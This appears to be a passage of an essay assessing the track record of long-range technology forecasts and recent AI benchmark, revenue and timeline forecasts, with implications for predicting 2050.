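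Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, later led a second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which applied the 30% rule to 423 forecasts of ten years or more. These covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Within this group, looking further ahead made no clear difference to accuracy. Forecasts that extended trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Her team could verify only 57% of the forecasts it considered specific enough to check, so the sample may favour quantities that governments measure regularly.

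For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each had come true. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in any country had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76, or 76%.

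That rule is much easier to satisfy than the one Fye's team used. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but it would fail under the 30% rule because the window didn't open until mid-2012. The two results can't be compared directly, and neither is the true accuracy of long-range forecasting.

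The military list also includes forecasts that contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another expected none on any ground or air platform. A planner in 1999 would not have known which to believe. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, conclude that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they repeat the figure as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accuracy.

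Their most useful result, which resembles Albright's, is that statements about sensing, communication and computing scored higher on average (0.87) than those about weapons, vehicles and armour (0.65). But the researchers did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody had forecast. They consider this a serious gap, because failing to expect a weapon can hurt an army as much as spending money on one that never works.

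*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference to accuracy. If that pattern holds for AI, a projection of productivity in 2050 deserves less trust than a projection of chip efficiency, even before accounting for the extra assumptions it needs.

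### Probabilities given 25 years in advance

Few of these old forecasters gave probabilities. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses some probability forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists estimated how likely various countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered which countries' borders would change over those periods.

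The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing in 25 years. Anyone who always predicted no change would have been right at least 75% of the time. A raw hit rate is therefore a poor measure of skill on these questions, and comparing specialists with generalists is more informative. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short-range forecasts.

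This is evidence that knowledge can still help with forecasts 25 years ahead, at least on a subject whose causes are fairly well understood, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, the probability scale was flawed, and these questions were not a priority when the project began.

Tetlock's team also examined how people add up risk over time. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

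1 − (1 − f)^T

Someone who gives a technology a 5% chance of arriving in any one year should give it a 71% chance of arriving over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050. Adding the yearly chances gives 120%, which is impossible. Some people instead give much the same answer for 5 years as for 25, because they judge how likely the event feels and pay little attention to the period. A forecast for 2050 can therefore be wrong even if the forecaster understands the technology well.

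### Why the old records are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence to help the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide how far to rely on long-range forecasts. He commissioned the Mullins study as part of this search, but concluded, for seven reasons, that little can be learned from past forecasting exercises.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. When this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no count for exactly that year, and people disagree about where a city ends.

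Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Being right half the time shows good calibration if a forecaster claimed 50% confidence, but severe overconfidence if they claimed 90%. Usually nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the latest trend, would have predicted, so we can't tell whether the forecasts were hard to get right. Mullins found that long-range forecasts beat uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how her study modelled a guess.

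He also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since in most cases there was no plan to check the results. Researchers could seldom show why one group did better than another, because nobody had assigned forecasting methods at random. Finally, old forecasts may differ too much from current ones in subject and method to be a useful comparison.

Short-range AI forecasts avoid several of these problems. Benchmarks give precise scores, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel states probabilities, and somebody usually checks the answer within a year or two. The last problem remains, because a question about next year's test score may have little in common with one about the economy in 2050.

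### AI researchers' forecasts from 2016

The longest record of AI forecasts comes from the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was impressed. By his count, the median forecast had been too early for six milestones and too late for six. His table appears to show at least seven that were late or overdue, but this hardly affects the verdict. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. They were too optimistic about folding laundry and providing telephone banking. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, was not reached by the date they had been 90% sure AI would reach it.

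The survey team asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and those forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the new median forecasts, and none arrived later. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey began, including winning at poker, which respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

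Alexander suspects that respondents gave whatever waiting time sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. Someone who always answers "in about six years" will seem prescient about a 2022 event if asked in 2016, but foolish if asked in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Respondents were also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders.

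The 2016 forecasts look worse now than when Alexander graded them, because the milestones with the most distant dates were still unresolved in 2023. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. Respondents in 2022 expected it in 2037. By October 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Mathematicians have not checked all these results, but if even one meets that standard, the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late.

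### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's September 2025 finding that both experts and superforecasters had predicted too little progress on three tests: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

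One large group of forecasters predicted a single year of AI progress rather well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, even though the best score at the survey's starting point was only 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, but too high for SWE-bench Verified.

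| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 88% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Panel experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
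| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The respondents forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which a model probably could not have reached honestly, because faulty tasks limited a sound model to about 84%. They had no way of knowing this, so their error reflects the test's flaws as much as their view of AI.

The most striking miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute's median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 was then found to have scored 33%, so AI reached the level forecast for 2030 almost at once.

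The set contained only 15 problems, so the percentages look more precise than they are. A score of 14% is about two problems, and 33% is five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The experts did underestimate progress, but a lucky result on two or three problems would account for much of the gap.

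Before the survey closed, AI had almost reached the 80% time horizon that the panel's experts forecast for the end of the year. METR had measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the experts' forecast of 3 hours and 24 minutes. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow by the remaining 18 minutes in less than three weeks.

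Some older evidence suggests that forecasters do not underestimate everything connected with AI. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy examined a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research publication and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

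Metaculus users have some skill at forecasting AI. Alexander reports a comparison between their forecasts and a simple formula that uses only how often something has happened before. On 1,373 yes-or-no questions, users beat the formula by an average of 1.25 points. On the 56 questions about AI, they beat it by 0.88, or about 70% as much. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may choose harder questions about it.

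### How the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* contains dozens of statements specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, turned the quantitative ones into a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events have kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time events actually took

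In the scenario, published in April 2025, a leading AI company reached a value of $500 billion that June. OpenAI had reached that value by October, so growth that was predicted to take two months took about six. By this simple calculation, progress was one-third as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

Other results were mixed. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. AI's speed-up of research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate. For example, early AI assistants that could order food or book travel struggled to win regular users, while coding agents spread quickly.

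Their first overall estimate, in February 2026, was about 65%. By July, new data had raised it to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. In the scenario, AI advances rapidly during 2027, from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. The next table shows how a constant pace since April 2025 would change those dates.

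| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

A constant pace is a doubtful assumption. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment the 65% estimate put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The table is also based on the assumption that the later parts of the story will happen. Good predictions about revenue and coding agents in 2025 are only indirect evidence that automated coding leads to superintelligence in a year or two.

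The authors graded their own work, and several of their choices affect the result. They averaged within each category, then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this method a worse measure.

The grade for the time horizon forecast depends heavily on which curve is used. The time horizon was advancing at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve published in 2025, but that graph contained an error. It was advancing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model, which the graph was meant to show. The second comparison is a reasonable way to judge the model, but readers in 2025 saw the faulty curve, and an outside grader might have used that one.

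The authors published a spreadsheet of all their quantitative grades, so others can repeat the exercise with different choices. The 65% estimate was also unflattering to a group known for predicting early dates. Still, someone without a stake in the result should do the next round of grading.

### Todd's comparison and his own mistakes

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and he thinks not by much. His rule of thumb is that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

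At the slow end, that is a threefold error, which looks small only because the original period was short. A company leader who promised something within five years and was wrong by the same factor would be ten years late. These leaders also use their forecasts to raise money, so the forecasts are partly advertising.

Todd belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and has published his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026, but this can explain only part of the gap, since 94% on the corrected set would equal at least about 55% on the old one, still far above the 32% he forecast.

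He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but he puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. The 53% is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the problems change every few months. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track. Three of his five panel forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two were much too low.

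AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved one, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. When he made his forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

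One of Todd's two explanations for his errors is that he often put his forecast halfway between the old and new rates of AI progress. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after. Someone who expected 11.5 points a year would have been about five points too low after 18 months, or four months behind actual progress.

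The halfway forecast was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty at the time. If progress had returned to its earlier rate, it would have been too high, so one outcome can't show whether it was a mistake.

His other explanation is that he judged gains at low scores in percentage points instead of along the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. This error led him to expect too little from models that were still scoring badly. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

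Cautious economic forecasts were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. But this was easy to get right, because anyone who assumed that the economy would carry on as before would have predicted the same. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

Among economic measures, forecasters most clearly underestimated company revenue. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd, by contrast, now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion a year in combined revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 could be too high.

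### How much these results say about 2050

Most of the AI forecasts whose target dates have passed were made no more than two years ahead. Only the 2016 survey covers close to ten years, and its questions about the 2030s and later are still unresolved, except where AI reached the milestone early. This biases the record, because by 2026 a forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2066 can only have been proved wrong by AI reaching it sooner.

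The many recent misses are also less evidence than they appear, because they share a cause. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks at about the same time, so a forecaster who failed to expect them was wrong about all three. If n forecast errors have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information on forecasters' average bias as this many independent errors:

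n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but almost all the recent AI forecasts cover the same period of rapid progress, so adding another benchmark from 2025 provides little evidence of how accurate forecasters would be in a slower period.

It is risky to move a forecast for 2050 earlier just because forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too slow. Fye and colleagues, and later Mullins, found that forecasters were about as likely to put an event too early as too late. If spending levelled off in the 2030s, a correction based on a period of rapid growth would make the forecast worse.

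The resolved questions are also far more often about test scores than deployment, because test scores are easy to check. Forecasters who expected progress on FrontierMath to come three years later than it did could still expect hospitals and builders to rely on AI sooner than they will. The closest evidence on deployment is the few adoption and revenue figures from 2025 and 2026, and the much older predictions that Wise examined.
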